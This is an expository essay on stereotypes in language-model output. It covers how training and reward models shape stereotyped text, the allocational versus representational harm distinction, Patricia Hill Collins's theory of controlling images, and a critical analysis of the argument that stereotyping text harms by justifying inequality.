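# Controlling Images in Generated Language: Stereotypes as a Justification for Oppression

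## Stereotypes, generated text and two kinds of harm

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. People use language models, mostly through chatbots, to produce stories, letters, summaries and advice. Some of this text contains stereotypes about women, Black people, poor people, disabled people and other social groups. When a language model helps decide who gets a job or a loan, it may cause people to be turned down unfairly. But most generated text isn't used to make decisions like these; people just read it. Does a stereotype in generated text do harm if nobody loses a job, a loan or anything else because of it, and if so, why?

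Researchers on language technology have taken one explanation of how stereotypes cause harm from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who called stereotypes that make a group's subordination look natural or deserved "controlling images". Whether this explanation is right depends partly on how one defines a stereotype, and current definitions differ on whether justifying oppression is part of what a stereotype does.

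### What counts as a stereotype

A stereotype is a trait that people widely associate with a social group and apply to its members because they belong to it. *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025), a survey of research on finding stereotypes in text, gives the examples "Older employees struggle with technology" and "Asian people are good at math". As the second example shows, a stereotype need not be an insult. A stereotype also differs from prejudice, which is a negative feeling towards a group, and from discrimination, which is conduct that puts the group at a disadvantage. Someone can know a stereotype, and even repeat it, without feeling prejudice or discriminating.

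A stereotype also has to be familiar, and Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021) use this to distinguish stereotyping from plain disparagement in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*. Calling a group the worst kind of people insults any group, but calling a group bad at driving is a stereotype only if people already associate that group with bad driving.

Some researchers define stereotypes more narrowly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) follows earlier work in defining them as traits associated with a group "in ways that reinforce existing social hierarchies", which are lasting rankings of social groups in power, resources and standing. This makes it true by definition that all stereotypes reinforce such rankings, even though whether they do is a question to investigate. Under the plainer definition, "Men don't know how to show emotions", another of the survey's examples, counts as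 a stereotype before anyone has established whether it reinforces a ranking of men and women, or in whose favour.

### How a language model comes to write one

A language model can learn stereotypes without anyone intending it to. Developers first train it on a large body of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts each next word well. If that writing mostly refers to nurses as "she", the model has to give "she" a high probability after "nurse" to predict well. The model at this stage is called a base model.

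In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) could check the link between training text and output directly because they used OLMo 7B, a model whose training text is public. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words that appeared in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words, led by homemaker at 84.8 percent. The researchers then had three versions of the model write more than three million responses about people in these occupations. The base model's gender proportions closely followed those of the training text but understated women slightly more. The training text already underrepresented women relative to US labour statistics, so the model's output did not simply reflect the real workforce.

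Base models make poor assistants, so developers train them further. They show the model examples of good answers, and they also use human ratings. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better. A separate program called a reward model learns to give every answer a score, r, such that the scores predict the raters' choices:

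P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of two gives about 88 percent. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. The formula has no term for stereotypes, so the effect of this training on them depends on what the raters liked. The language model will write fewer stereotyped answers if the raters tended to mark them down, but it may write more if the raters tended to enjoy them or failed to notice the stereotypes.

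Elle tested seven published reward models and found no common pattern. One test pairs a sentence such as "He is an Arab from the Middle East" with three continuations: that he is probably a terrorist, that he is a pacifist, and an irrelevant one about a dog wanting a walk. Two of the reward models favoured the stereotyped continuation. Three others rated all three about equally, which looks more like a failure to follow the text than fairness. Most of Elle's data date from the third quarter of 2024, and later reward models may well behave differently. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that human ratings automatically filter out stereotypes.

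*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tracks how gender in generated stories changes over the course of training. At four points in training, the 7-billion-parameter version of a newer model, OLMo 3, wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations without being told whether the worker was a man or a woman. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 3.14 times as high after training on tasks with checkable solutions. The largest increase came from the example answers, before the model was trained on preferences. It isn't clear why, since female words outnumbered male ones in those examples by only 7.7 percent. Training made women more common across occupations but kept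 the stereotypical order of those occupations. Secretaries and nurses were still the most likely to be women, and carpenters and mechanics were by far the least likely.

Race shows a similar split between a model's explicit statements and its associations. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B with and without the later training. The training reduced the model's acceptance rate from 49.6 percent to 8.1 percent for statements that openly tied something negative to a racial group. But when the model had to pair the words "black" and "white" with negative items, an indirect test of bias, the stereotyped pairing rose from 64.1 percent to 91.4 percent. An unbiased model would split the items evenly. The figure fell to 38.5 percent when the prompts included racial names, which fits the explanation in the paper's subtitle, that the training had reduced the model's awareness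 of race. In two much smaller Llama models, *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that overt bias fell almost to zero while indirect bias stayed about the same. *Aligning to What?* (2025) also found that training on human preferences did little to change covert biases in the base model. It is therefore unsettled whether later training strengthens hidden associations. Pairing words is also very different from writing a story, but a model that rejects an openly stated stereotype may still build a character out of it.

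### Allocational and representational harm

If it does build such a character, most researchers would classify any resulting harm using a distinction from 2017. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) traces this distinction to work by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Crawford brought it to a wide audience the same year in *The Trouble with Bias*, her 2017 keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

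Allocational (or "allocative") harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between groups. Crawford's example, as reported in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, was a bank whose software keeps denying mortgages to women. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group as lesser, demeans it or leaves it out. Crawford's example was Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. Crawford held that this sort of harm can occur "regardless of whether resources are being withheld". The lecture also contrasted how the two harms show themselves. A denied mortgage is a discrete event with a date and a sum of money attached, while the effects of a demeaning portrayal are slow, diffuse and hard to put into a formula.

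The wording of the second definition has changed over the years. In the lecture, as Gizmodo reported it, a system did representational harm when it strengthened the subordination of certain groups on the basis of their identity. That describes an effect on society, which a given portrayal may or may not have. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, a survey of research on bias, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) wrote instead of systems that show some groups in a less favourable light than others, demean them or fail to recognise that they exist. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) keep nearly the same terms in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. One can check a text against this later wording by reading it, but the wording doesn't explain why a text that meets it is harmful.

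One kind of harm can also lead to the other. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white Americans. The association is demeaning in itself, and it could also keep someone from getting a job if an employer looks up an applicant and gets the impression that they have a criminal record. Crawford used the case to show this connection, but insisted that the association would be a problem outside hiring too.

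According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Crawford went further and argued that biases of representation lie at the root of every allocational harm. Sweeney's case doesn't support so broad a claim. A benefits office's software could garble hyphenated surnames and so reject hundreds of applications from one community, without anyone having portrayed that community in any way. Crawford's defenders could reply that software written with only some people's surnames in mind has already left the others out. Perhaps it has, but that reply uses "representation" in a very broad sense.

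### Two systems and one applicant

Two invented systems illustrate the distinction. In the first, a county office that distributes food aid uses software to screen applications. A mother of two applies. The software has learned from past decisions, in which caseworkers doubted people from her neighbourhood more often than others. It rates her a likely fraud and the office turns her down, while a family across town with the same income and rent receives aid. This is allocational harm, and Shelby and colleagues cite research on real systems that wrongly deny welfare benefits to people of colour. An auditor could look for this harm by comparing refusal rates between groups. The office could reverse its decision and pay what it owes, but she and her children would still have gone hungry for weeks.

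The other system is a general-purpose language model. A user asks it for a short story about a mother who applies for food aid, and says nothing about her race, her age or whether she works. The model makes her Black, unmarried and unemployed, has her lie about her income, and gives the last line to a weary clerk who has seen many such cases. The story doesn't affect anyone's application for aid, so any harm it does is representational.

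One such story doesn't show much, since novelists write about dishonest mothers too. Dev and colleagues point out that the impact of stereotyping is easier to see across many outputs than in a single remark. If the user requests a hundred stories about a Black mother and a hundred about a white mother, and the mother lies in sixty of the first group and ten of the second, the model has associated dishonesty with Black mothers. It could also do less noticeable harm by leaving people out. If none of the mothers in the two hundred stories has a job, the stories leave out women who work and still can't afford food.

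The stories could affect the woman at the county office in several ways. A caseworker who has read many of them might check her form more closely. Voters might favour stricter rules after reading them, and the office would then build those rules into its software. An engineer short of training data might ask a language model to invent applications, including fraudulent ones, and train the screening software on them. The stereotype would then affect her score even if nobody believed it. She might also read such a story herself and decide not to apply, in which case the office's figures would show no refusal. Unfair refusals could in turn influence later stories, because they leave records of "suspected fraud" that writers quote and models learn from. Each of these causal claims needs its own evidence.

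People who object to the story disagree about what is wrong with it. Some think it does harm by justifying inequality. Portraying the mother as a liar makes it seem reasonable that families like hers go without, which helps the inequality persist. Others think the portrayal itself wrongs Black mothers, whether or not it changes any reader's beliefs. Still others consider the story harmful to the extent that it leads to traceable material losses, such as refused applications or smaller benefits. People who hold these three views will often condemn the same text, but they would disagree about a story that a user reads once, disbelieves entirely and deletes. The portrayal is just as demeaning in that case, but it has persuaded nobody and caused no material loss.

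## What Collins means by a controlling image

During the twentieth century, Black feminist writers in the United States examined how advertisements, films, government reports and scholarship portrayed Black women. In doing so, they developed the idea that a portrayal can harm people by making their circumstances look deserved. The best-known version of this idea is Patricia Hill Collins's theory of controlling images.

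### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Ashley Lamarre traces the concept's history in *Staving Off and Serving Up Inventions* (2025), an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog. Early writers had no agreed term for it. They wrote about myths or sexual stereotypes and relied on nicknames their readers knew, such as "mammy" and "jezebel".

In 1949 Claudia Jones, an organiser in the American Communist Party, criticised the stereotype of the mammy, a Black servant who lives for the white family she works for, in an essay called *An End to the Neglect of the Problems of the Negro Woman!* At the time, employers were dismissing Black women from industrial jobs that had opened to them during the Second World War, and many had to go back to cleaning and cooking in private homes. New York's labour commissioner had announced that household help was easy to find for the first time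 since the war, and Jones treated this as an admission that the women weren't leaving industry by choice. The mammy stereotype was useful to employers because it implied that Black women loved domestic work and so hadn't been forced back into it. Jones thought capitalists also kept Black women down because they feared that militant Black women would rouse other Black people to action.

Angela Davis, a philosopher and activist, criticised a different figure, the domineering Black matriarch, in a 1971 essay on women in the community of slaves. In *Women, Race and Class* (1981), Davis also corrected the history behind the mammy, disputing the assumption that the typical enslaved woman was a cook, maid or nursemaid in the owner's house. Slaveholders valued women, as they valued men, for the profit from their labour.

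Lamarre credits the term "controlling images" to the sociologist Cheryl Townsend Gilkes, though Collins acknowledged drawing on both Gilkes and Mae King in *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986), and used the phrase while summarising a 1973 article by King. King had argued that stereotypes of Black women were central to dehumanising them and exploiting their labour. Gilkes had explained that such images serve to punish Black women who threaten existing arrangements by resisting their treatment.

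Collins learned from both writers to ask who had the power to define a group and what they gained by defining it that way, instead of asking whether a stereotype is accurate.

The fullest account is the fourth chapter of *Black Feminist Thought*, which Collins published in 1990 and revised in 2000. There she describes controlling images as designed to make injustices such as racism and poverty look like "natural, normal, and inevitable parts of everyday life". She also ties them to intersectionality, the view that race, gender, class and other systems of power work together and produce distinct positions. For example, the welfare mother is a stereotype specific to poor Black women, rather than a set of separate stereotypes about Black people, women and the poor.

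*Black Sexual Politics* (2004) extended the analysis to images of Black men. In a passage discussed on a Middlebury course page, Collins also argued that Black people sometimes take up a controlling image, such as the "bitch", to resist. Lamarre traces the concept through Collins's work up to 2019, the year *Intersectionality as Critical Social Theory* was published, and complains that most people who use the concept stop at *Black Feminist Thought*.

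### The mammy and the matriarch

The mammy is the image of a faithful, obedient and contented servant who loves her employer's children more than her own and accepts her place in the house, however much authority she has there. Collins argues that this image originally justified the exploitation of enslaved house servants. It persisted after slavery because it could also be used to explain why Black women stayed in domestic service. Collins notes that almost 60 percent of employed Black women in the United States were still domestic workers in 1940. The work kept them poor, but low pay looks less like exploitation if the worker is thought to do it out of love. White households gained most, because cheap help allowed many of them, including some working-class ones, to keep up their social position. The workers' own families lost a decent wage and the women's time at home.

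Advertisers based the pancake brand Aunt Jemima on the mammy and had Nancy Green, a formerly enslaved woman, promote it with cooking demonstrations. Quaker Oats dropped the name only in 2020. Collins also retells a scene from the poet Audre Lorde, who was pushing her two-year-old daughter through a supermarket in 1967 when a little white girl called out to her mother that she had seen "a baby maid". The arrangement looked natural to the girl, as if a Black child were born a maid. Collins finds the same expectation in offices, where Black women executives are penalized if they don't seem warm and nurturing.

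The matriarch is the bad Black mother, in contrast to the mammy, who is the good one. In this stereotype, she works long hours away from home, so her children go unsupervised and fail at school, and she is so overbearing that men leave her or never marry her. The image spread through Daniel Patrick Moynihan's 1965 report for the US government, *The Negro Family: The Case for National Action*. It excuses Black poverty by blaming mothers, rather than underfunded schools, poor housing and discriminatory employers, when children do badly, so nobody has to pay to fix these problems. Collins adds that the image warned white women, many of whom were taking jobs in these years, that being assertive could leave them poor, alone and unfeminine.

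Decades earlier, two Black scholars, W. E. B. Du Bois and E. Franklin Frazier, had described the same high rates of families headed by women, but they saw these families as a result of poverty and racial oppression. The matriarchy thesis treated them as a cause of poverty instead, which shifted the blame from society to the mother.

### The welfare mother, step by step

The same change of direction is easier to follow in the image of the welfare mother. Collins begins with the economy after the Second World War, when Black Americans were winning access to benefits that officials had long denied them, but manufacturers were moving jobs abroad or replacing skilled work with unskilled. About a third of Black families were officially poor, on average, over this period.

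Suppose a woman with two children loses her job when her employer moves the factory overseas. The other jobs she can find pay less than childcare would cost, so she claims the benefits she is legally entitled to. So far her poverty has public causes, including a company's decision, local wages and the price of childcare. A government that wanted to help her could act on any of them.

The stereotype replaces this history with a character, the welfare mother, who stays at home because she likes it there. She avoids work, has no husband and teaches her children to live as she does. Because the stereotype leaves out the factory, her poverty seems to come from her habits, and her children's poverty will seem to come from the habits she taught them.

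This makes a different set of policies look sensible. On this view, raising her benefits would reward idleness and cutting them would push her into work. If she had fewer children, fewer people would grow up with her values. Collins argues that the image justified attempts to limit the fertility of poor Black women, and cites research by Dorothy Roberts on Black girls in cities, who were more likely than white suburban girls to be steered towards the contraceptives Norplant and Depo-Provera. After Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, the figure became the greedier "welfare queen", who lived well at taxpayers' expense. Collins thinks this image diverted attention from the effects of cuts to programmes that fed children and housed working families. Cuts that left the woman from the factory without enough to eat could now be seen as fair to people who work.

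The politicians who made the cuts gained from this, as did taxpayers who might otherwise have paid more. Employers stood to gain as well. Collins points out that public programmes had allowed many Black workers to refuse the badly paid jobs their parents had done.

Even an accurate portrait wouldn't support these policies. If some claimants did prefer benefits to work, that would explain neither why the factory closed nor why a third of Black families were poor. A generated story in which a Black mother lies to a weary clerk about her income to get food aid likewise never explains why the mother has no money.

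Collins traces the image of the welfare mother to the "breeder woman" of slavery, whom slave owners portrayed as able to bear children as easily as an animal. Owners wanted enslaved women to have more children because each child was valuable property. By the late twentieth century, powerful people saw these women's descendants as having too many children, since their labour was no longer in demand. The same supposed trait now justified the opposite policy, which is some of Collins's best evidence that the interests of the powerful shape how people use these images.

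### The Black lady and the jezebel

The Black lady is a stereotype of a middle-class professional who stayed in school and worked hard, which at first looks like a compliment. In this stereotype, however, her job leaves her no time for men or has made her too assertive for any man to marry, and she supposedly got it through affirmative action, the policy of favouring groups that have faced discrimination. Her qualifications can't disprove this, because anyone who thinks she owes her success to favouritism can attribute them to favouritism too. The image provides an excuse for limiting affirmative action and gives colleagues a reason to doubt her achievements. It benefits people who compete with her for jobs, especially white men, who can regard her post as one that should have been theirs. According to Collins, many Black men also believe that she has taken a job meant for them.

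The jezebel is an image of Black women as sexually insatiable. Under slavery it excused white men who raped Black women, because a woman who was assumed to always want sex could not be seen as refusing it. It also made frequent pregnancies look like the result of the women's own sexual appetites, although slave owners profited from the children. In Collins's account, the image also marks the limits of respectability, because a white woman can show that she is respectable by being unlike the jezebel.

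The modern form of the jezebel image is the "hoochie" of popular music. Collins's main example is "Hoochie Mama", a song by the rap group 2 Live Crew that earned money for both the group and white-controlled media companies. Collins was as worried about the song's reception as about its lyrics. Many Black listeners did not object to such portrayals, and Collins thought that the more an image circulated among Black Americans, the more they would believe it. When Collins asked friends, students and colleagues about hoochies, they sorted them into types, from women who dress a certain way for clubs to "gold-diggers" who try to get pregnant by athletes.

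### How the images work

Collins connects all five figures to a habit of dividing the world into opposed pairs, such as white and Black, male and female, reason and emotion, or fact and opinion. Each term gets its meaning from its opposite, and people usually settle the tension between the two by ranking one above the other. Black women end up on the lower side of several pairs at once, which can seem to prove that they belong there. Slave states, for instance, kept Black women from learning to read, and defenders of slavery could then say that these women lacked the knowledge to judge for themselves.

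Another of these pairs divides people into subjects, who think and decide, and objects, whom the subjects describe and manage. The sociologist Judith Rollins experienced this while working as a domestic servant for six months for her research. Her employers once carried on a conversation around her as she ate lunch in the kitchen. She took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they showed no sign of noticing. Collins argues that treating someone as less than a person makes it easier to mistreat them, because the mistreater no longer sees them as a being like themselves.

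The images also contradict one another. The matriarch is said to harm her children by going out to work, and the welfare mother by staying at home. The same woman may be pressured to act as a submissive mammy at work and then blamed as a matriarch for being strong at home. Collins quotes the literary scholar Wahneema Lubiano, who observed that Black women are blamed for Black disadvantage whether they fail or succeed. These contradictions need not weaken the images, because they apply to different women, or to the same woman at different times of day, so whatever a Black woman does, one of the images can be used to blame her for her situation.

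Schools, news media and government agencies keep the images in circulation, whether or not the people who run them intend any harm. Research on Black women's sexuality, for example, mostly concerns AIDS and teenage pregnancy, so even scholars who want to help can end up presenting that sexuality as a social problem. In a later chapter, Collins explains why experts repeat stereotypes. Scholars have to convince their colleagues, and a scholarly community loses credibility if it strays too far from what the public believes. A claim that Black single mothers abuse welfare therefore fits what people already think, while the mothers' own accounts of job discrimination, poor housing and street violence look like special pleading. Collins also argues that Black institutions, including churches, families and historically Black colleges, have resisted racist images while passing on some of the sexist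 ones.

Internalisation occurs when people come to see themselves in an image that portrays them. Many of Collins's examples are from novels. In Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye*, Pecola Breedlove, an unloved eleven-year-old, thinks she is ugly because she doesn't have blue eyes. Her mother neglects her own family and dotes on the white children in her care. Collins also describes Black women raising families alone who think that if they had been less strong, they would have found a partner or kept their sons out of trouble with the law. This explanation overlooks the prison system, which left fewer men for Black women to marry. According to a figure Collins takes from Davis, Black Americans were almost eight times as likely as white Americans to be in prison.

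Collins's answer to internalisation is self-definition, in which Black women describe their own lives instead of accepting descriptions from people with power over them. The 1986 article distinguishes this from self-valuation, in which women prize the very traits that others ridicule. A woman mocked as bossy could decide to stay assertive because assertiveness has kept her family alive. Both take practice among people one trusts, and Collins finds them in friendships, between mothers and daughters, and in the songs of blues singers such as Bessie Smith. A study by the sociologist Bonnie Thornton Dill found domestic workers who deferred to white employers but taught their children not to, so an employer who saw them only at work could easily have believed in the mammy image.

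### False beliefs, insults and compliments

To recognise a controlling image, one has to identify the arrangement it makes acceptable and the people who benefit. A stereotype can be false without being a controlling image. The belief that most enslaved women worked indoors is a historical mistake, and it becomes part of a controlling image if it helps people to think that slavery was gentle or that Black women are suited to housework. A controlling image can also contain accurate information, as the matriarch did about who headed many Black households. Calling a neighbour an idiot may hurt her, but the insult is not a controlling image because it gives nobody a reason to pay all women like her less.

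A controlling image can be complimentary. Collins quotes Nancy White, a 73-year-old Black woman, whose mother used to say that the Black woman was the white man's mule and the white woman was his dog. The dog gets a pat on the head and sleeps in the house, but the master doesn't treat either of them as a person. Collins concluded that replacing negative stereotypes with positive ones might bring better treatment for a while but would leave the control in place.

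The "strong Black woman" is the clearest case. She isn't among the five main figures, but later in *Black Feminist Thought* Collins discusses the "superstrong Black mother", an image that Black men often promote when they sincerely praise their own mothers. To keep that praise, a mother has to keep putting everyone else's needs before hers. Collins repeats a story from the writer Michele Wallace, who was watching the news with a friend, a Black psychologist who ran a clinic. The report showed a Black woman in bed under blankets, surrounded by small children, in a filthy flat that had been without heat or hot water for days. The friend said, "That's a strong sister," and bowed his head. His admiration was probably genuine, but he treated the cold flat as a test of her character rather than a problem the landlord should be called to fix.

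The "angry Black woman" isn't on the list either, as an essay in Public Seminar pointed out in 2016. Lamarre regards her as an outgrowth of Sapphire, the quarrelsome wife in the radio and television comedy *Amos 'n' Andy*. Collins discussed Sapphire in 1986 as a label for ridiculing assertive women, and many of Sapphire's traits reappear in the matriarch. But the angry Black woman also has a separate use, which is to let people ignore a woman's complaint by attributing her anger to her nature instead of to how others have treated her. Lamarre cites Audre Lorde's account of how this image stifled political organising within the feminist movement.

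### Criticisms

Perhaps the most obvious objection is that audiences don't simply absorb what they see. The cultural critic Joan Morgan raises a version of this in *Controlled Images and Cultural Reassembly* (2019). Morgan reads Collins as describing a one-way flow, in which white-controlled institutions produce images and everyone else receives them, and argues that the internet was already making this model obsolete when the revised edition of *Black Feminist Thought* appeared. Black women now publish their own photographs, profiles and hashtags. Morgan calls these "avatars", partial selves that women choose deliberately and often enjoy. Morgan attended a Beyoncé concert where live and projected versions of the singer appeared on stage together, and it was hard to tell which was real. Morgan also thinks that Black feminist theory has dwelt on sexual trauma and neglected pleasure.

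Collins had already conceded part of this. She wrote that most Black American women do not define themselves as mammies, matriarchs or welfare mothers, and cited Jacqueline Bobo's finding that Black women who watched the film *The Color Purple* were not passive viewers. Elsewhere in the book, she calls controlling images "virtually impossible to escape". The two statements are compatible if a woman can reject an image and still have to deal with people who believe it. Knowing she is honest does little for a claimant if her caseworker thinks women like her are frauds. Morgan accepts that selfies and hashtags don't end structural racism.

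Digital culture hasn't got rid of the old figures either. Lamarre was teaching a course on controlling images during the 2024 US presidential election. Kamala Harris had every means to present herself as she liked, yet one student sent Lamarre a TikTok comment that called her a jezebel, and the class discussed a television interview in which Drew Barrymore begged her to be "Mamala of the country". Morgan is right that Collins has less to offer on pictures that Black women make of themselves, but her older model fits a chatbot's story about a Black mother fairly well, because the woman portrayed had no hand in it.

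The Public Seminar essay raises a different problem, which is how a woman can know that in resisting one image she isn't fitting another, if there is an image for every kind of conduct. The essay adds that Collins's examples of women who break free are fictional. That is too strong, since the same chapter ends with Lorene Cary's memoir, in which Cary's mother refuses to move when department-store managers dismiss her complaints. But Collins has no general answer to the problem. Self-definition lets a woman judge herself by a standard other than the images, but it can't stop other people from fitting whatever she does into one of them.

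The same feature is a problem for the theory as an explanation, because if submissive, assertive, idle and successful women all confirm it, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Collins also tends to write as though the need for an image were enough to produce it. In her account, nobody needed the image of the welfare mother while officials denied benefits to poor Black women, and the need arose once these women won access. But somebody has to invent or revive a stereotype, and others have to find it worth repeating. A defender of Collins could answer that many stereotypes are always in circulation, and that powerful people publish, fund and quote the ones that suit them.

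That version can be tested. It would be weakened if the image of the welfare mother had been just as common in newspapers and speeches before Black women could claim benefits, or in places where nobody wanted to cut those benefits. Collins gives dates that fit the theory but doesn't make these comparisons. Even if the dates matched perfectly, they wouldn't show that the images persuaded anyone to accept inequality, which would have to be tested with experiments.

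Collins never confined controlling images to one group, though it is open to doubt whether the account applies to anyone except Black women in the United States. All five images grew out of American slavery, domestic service and welfare politics, and Collins called the revised edition's treatment of other countries preliminary. But she also described an image that white women were expected to live up to, the "true woman" who was pious, pure, submissive and domestic, and *Black Sexual Politics* extended the idea to Black men. Other writers apply it more widely. Quinn Gentry, writing about public health, defines controlling images as words, actions and symbols that objectify "groups of people". Lamarre's dissertation at Penn State brings together Collins and Frantz Fanon, the anticolonial thinker from Martinique, and objects to the assumption that a theory by a Black woman about Black women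 must apply only to them.

The definition seems to apply more widely than the list. The stereotype that older employees struggle with technology, for example, has nothing to do with mammies or matriarchs, and on its own it may be just an unfair generalisation. To call it a controlling image, one would have to show that people use it to defend some arrangement, such as a company's habit of laying off its oldest staff first.

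## The case that stereotyping text is harmful because it helps justify inequality

Collins wrote about films, songs, newspapers and government reports. In a single sentence of their 2020 critique of research on language technology, Blodgett and colleagues cite her *Black Feminist Thought* for the claim that controlling images, such as stereotypes of Black women, provide an "ideological justification" for these women's continued oppression. They needed such a claim because their survey had found that many researchers who measured biased language couldn't say why it was harmful.

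### What the survey found

Blodgett and colleagues gathered all 146 papers they knew of on social bias in systems that process written language. They searched the field's main archive for papers up to May 2020 that contained the words "bias" or "fairness", then followed citations from those papers. For each paper, they recorded the harm the researchers gave as their motive and, separately, the harm their method measured or tried to reduce. A paper could count under more than one category of harm.

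| Concern | Papers giving it as a motive | Papers measuring or reducing it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable links between a system's behaviour and a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

Only four papers measured or reduced allocational harm, so at least 26 of the 30 that gave it as a motive studied something else. Conversely, at least eight papers measured stereotypes without giving them as a motive.

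In 16 percent of the papers, the researchers named a representational harm such as stereotyping and then added a more distant allocational harm, usually unfair screening of CVs. Many of them justified their work by the allocational harm without measuring it. This was especially common in research on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. For example, a researcher might show that the numbers for "engineer" are closer to those for "he" than to those for "she", and warn that an employer's CV filter could use them to rank women lower, without building or testing such a filter.

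On this reasoning, the stereotype matters only because of the filter. If a later test showed that the filter ranked women fairly, the researcher would have no reason left to object to the stereotype. Blodgett and colleagues therefore recommended that researchers treat representational harms as "harmful in their own right". They also asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why, since about a third of the papers had no apparent ethical concern behind them. Some treated bias simply as a source of errors.

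The survey predates today's chatbots, and only 17 of the papers it covered dealt with systems that model language or generate dialogue. But *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, again found narrow conceptions of bias, mostly centred on gender.

### The argument and the evidence it needs

Blodgett and colleagues draw on sociolinguistics, social psychology and Collins to explain why a stereotype would be harmful even if no CV filter ever used it. They argue that people use language to name groups and pass on beliefs about them, and that the names can imply a ranking. As evidence, they point to disputes over wording, such as the campaign to stop calling immigrants "illegal", or white speakers' insistence on keeping offensive place names over the objections of Indigenous speakers. These disputes show that people on both sides think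 words affect a group's standing, though they could be wrong about that.

Blodgett and colleagues don't number their steps, but the justification argument amounts to this:

1. Language carries stereotypes from one person to another.
2. Some of these stereotypes justify a social hierarchy, by making a group's low position look natural or deserved.
3. Language systems reproduce language that carries such stereotypes.
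4. Therefore, the output of these systems helps to maintain the hierarchy.

The first premise needs evidence that people pick up stereotypes from what they read and hear, not only from seeing who does which job. Researchers could test this by describing an invented group to people and later asking what they assume about a new member. Few people in the debate over stereotyping text would dispute this premise.

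The second is harder, because "justify" has two meanings. A stereotype may offer a reason that would support the hierarchy if it were true. Close reading can show this, as it does in Collins's analysis of the welfare mother. Or a stereotype may lead people to accept an inequality they would otherwise oppose. Showing that requires experiments, or comparisons between times and places where the stereotype was common and where it was rare. The conclusion depends on the second meaning, because a stereotype can't help maintain inequality by offering a reason that persuades nobody.

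Collins makes a stronger claim at the start of her chapter, that intersecting oppressions "could not continue without powerful ideological justifications". Blodgett and colleagues borrow only the claim that controlling images provide a justification. This is easier to defend, because inequality may also persist through force, habit or inherited money. But it also gives less reason to expect change from removing one stereotype, which might have little effect if several things hold a hierarchy in place.

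To support the third premise, researchers have to audit generated text, as *Marked Personas* (2023) does with natural-language prompts. The audit must find stereotypes that help justify inequality. A model that always portrays accountants as dull would not support the premise, because people don't use that stereotype to justify treating accountants unequally.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The argument also needs the premise that generated text makes people accept the hierarchy more than they otherwise would. In a town where every resident already believes that Black mothers cheat the food-aid office, one more generated story about a cheating mother might leave the hierarchy as secure as it was before. The premise could still be true there if residents would slowly have given up their belief without new stories to confirm it. To find out, researchers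 would have to compare people who read such stories with people who read something else, and follow up months later.

Such evidence was scarce for years. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) reports that systematic studies of real-world harm from language models were surprisingly hard to find, even after searching the literature and asking experts. In 2020 the final step of the argument was a plausible guess, though a lack of studies isn't evidence that the harm is absent.

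The argument also assumes that the hierarchy is unjust. A story can support a sensible hierarchy, for example by leading readers to trust surgeons more than first-year medical students.

### Harmful independently of what?

The phrase "in their own right" implies that representational harm doesn't depend on allocation. This could mean that the harm is independent of the system's own decisions, of anyone's later decisions, or of any effect at all. The story about the Black mother who lies to get food aid shows which of these readings the argument supports.

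The model that wrote the story does not decide who gets food aid. But if voters read many such stories and turn against the programme, the stories have helped to keep families like hers poor. So the argument fully supports the claim that text can be harmful even when the system that wrote it allocates nothing. This matters because most generated text comes from such systems.

Much of the harm from Collins's images comes through people's decisions, such as when employers set wages, legislators cut benefits or officials steer girls towards contraceptives. If the story makes a cut in food aid look fair and the county then makes the cut, the result is an indirect allocational harm. But the argument doesn't require anyone to identify a particular decision. Suppose the county leaves its payments unchanged for ten years while food prices rise, and nobody complains because claimants seem undeserving.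 The families are hungrier, but an auditor who compares refusal rates will find nothing because no official has sent a refusal letter. This harm still depends on what voters and officials choose, even if they choose to do nothing.

Loss of standing is the best example of harm that doesn't depend on how resources are later allocated, since a social hierarchy ranks groups by respect as well as money. The woman might receive her food aid in full and on time, and still live among neighbours who assume she lied to get it. Language may also affect how people see themselves. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which women who answered a questionnaire that used "he" for everyone gave themselves lower scores for motivation than women who read "he or she". The wording made no difference to men. Nobody withheld anything from these women,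 but their lower scores don't show that they accepted a lower place in society.

Havens and colleagues define biased language as language that creates or reinforces unequal power relations. They expect the two kinds of harm to be connected, because a system that has learned such language may work worse for some groups, who then lose resources or opportunities. This is another reason to object to stereotyping text, but it isn't evidence that the text is harmful apart from those losses.

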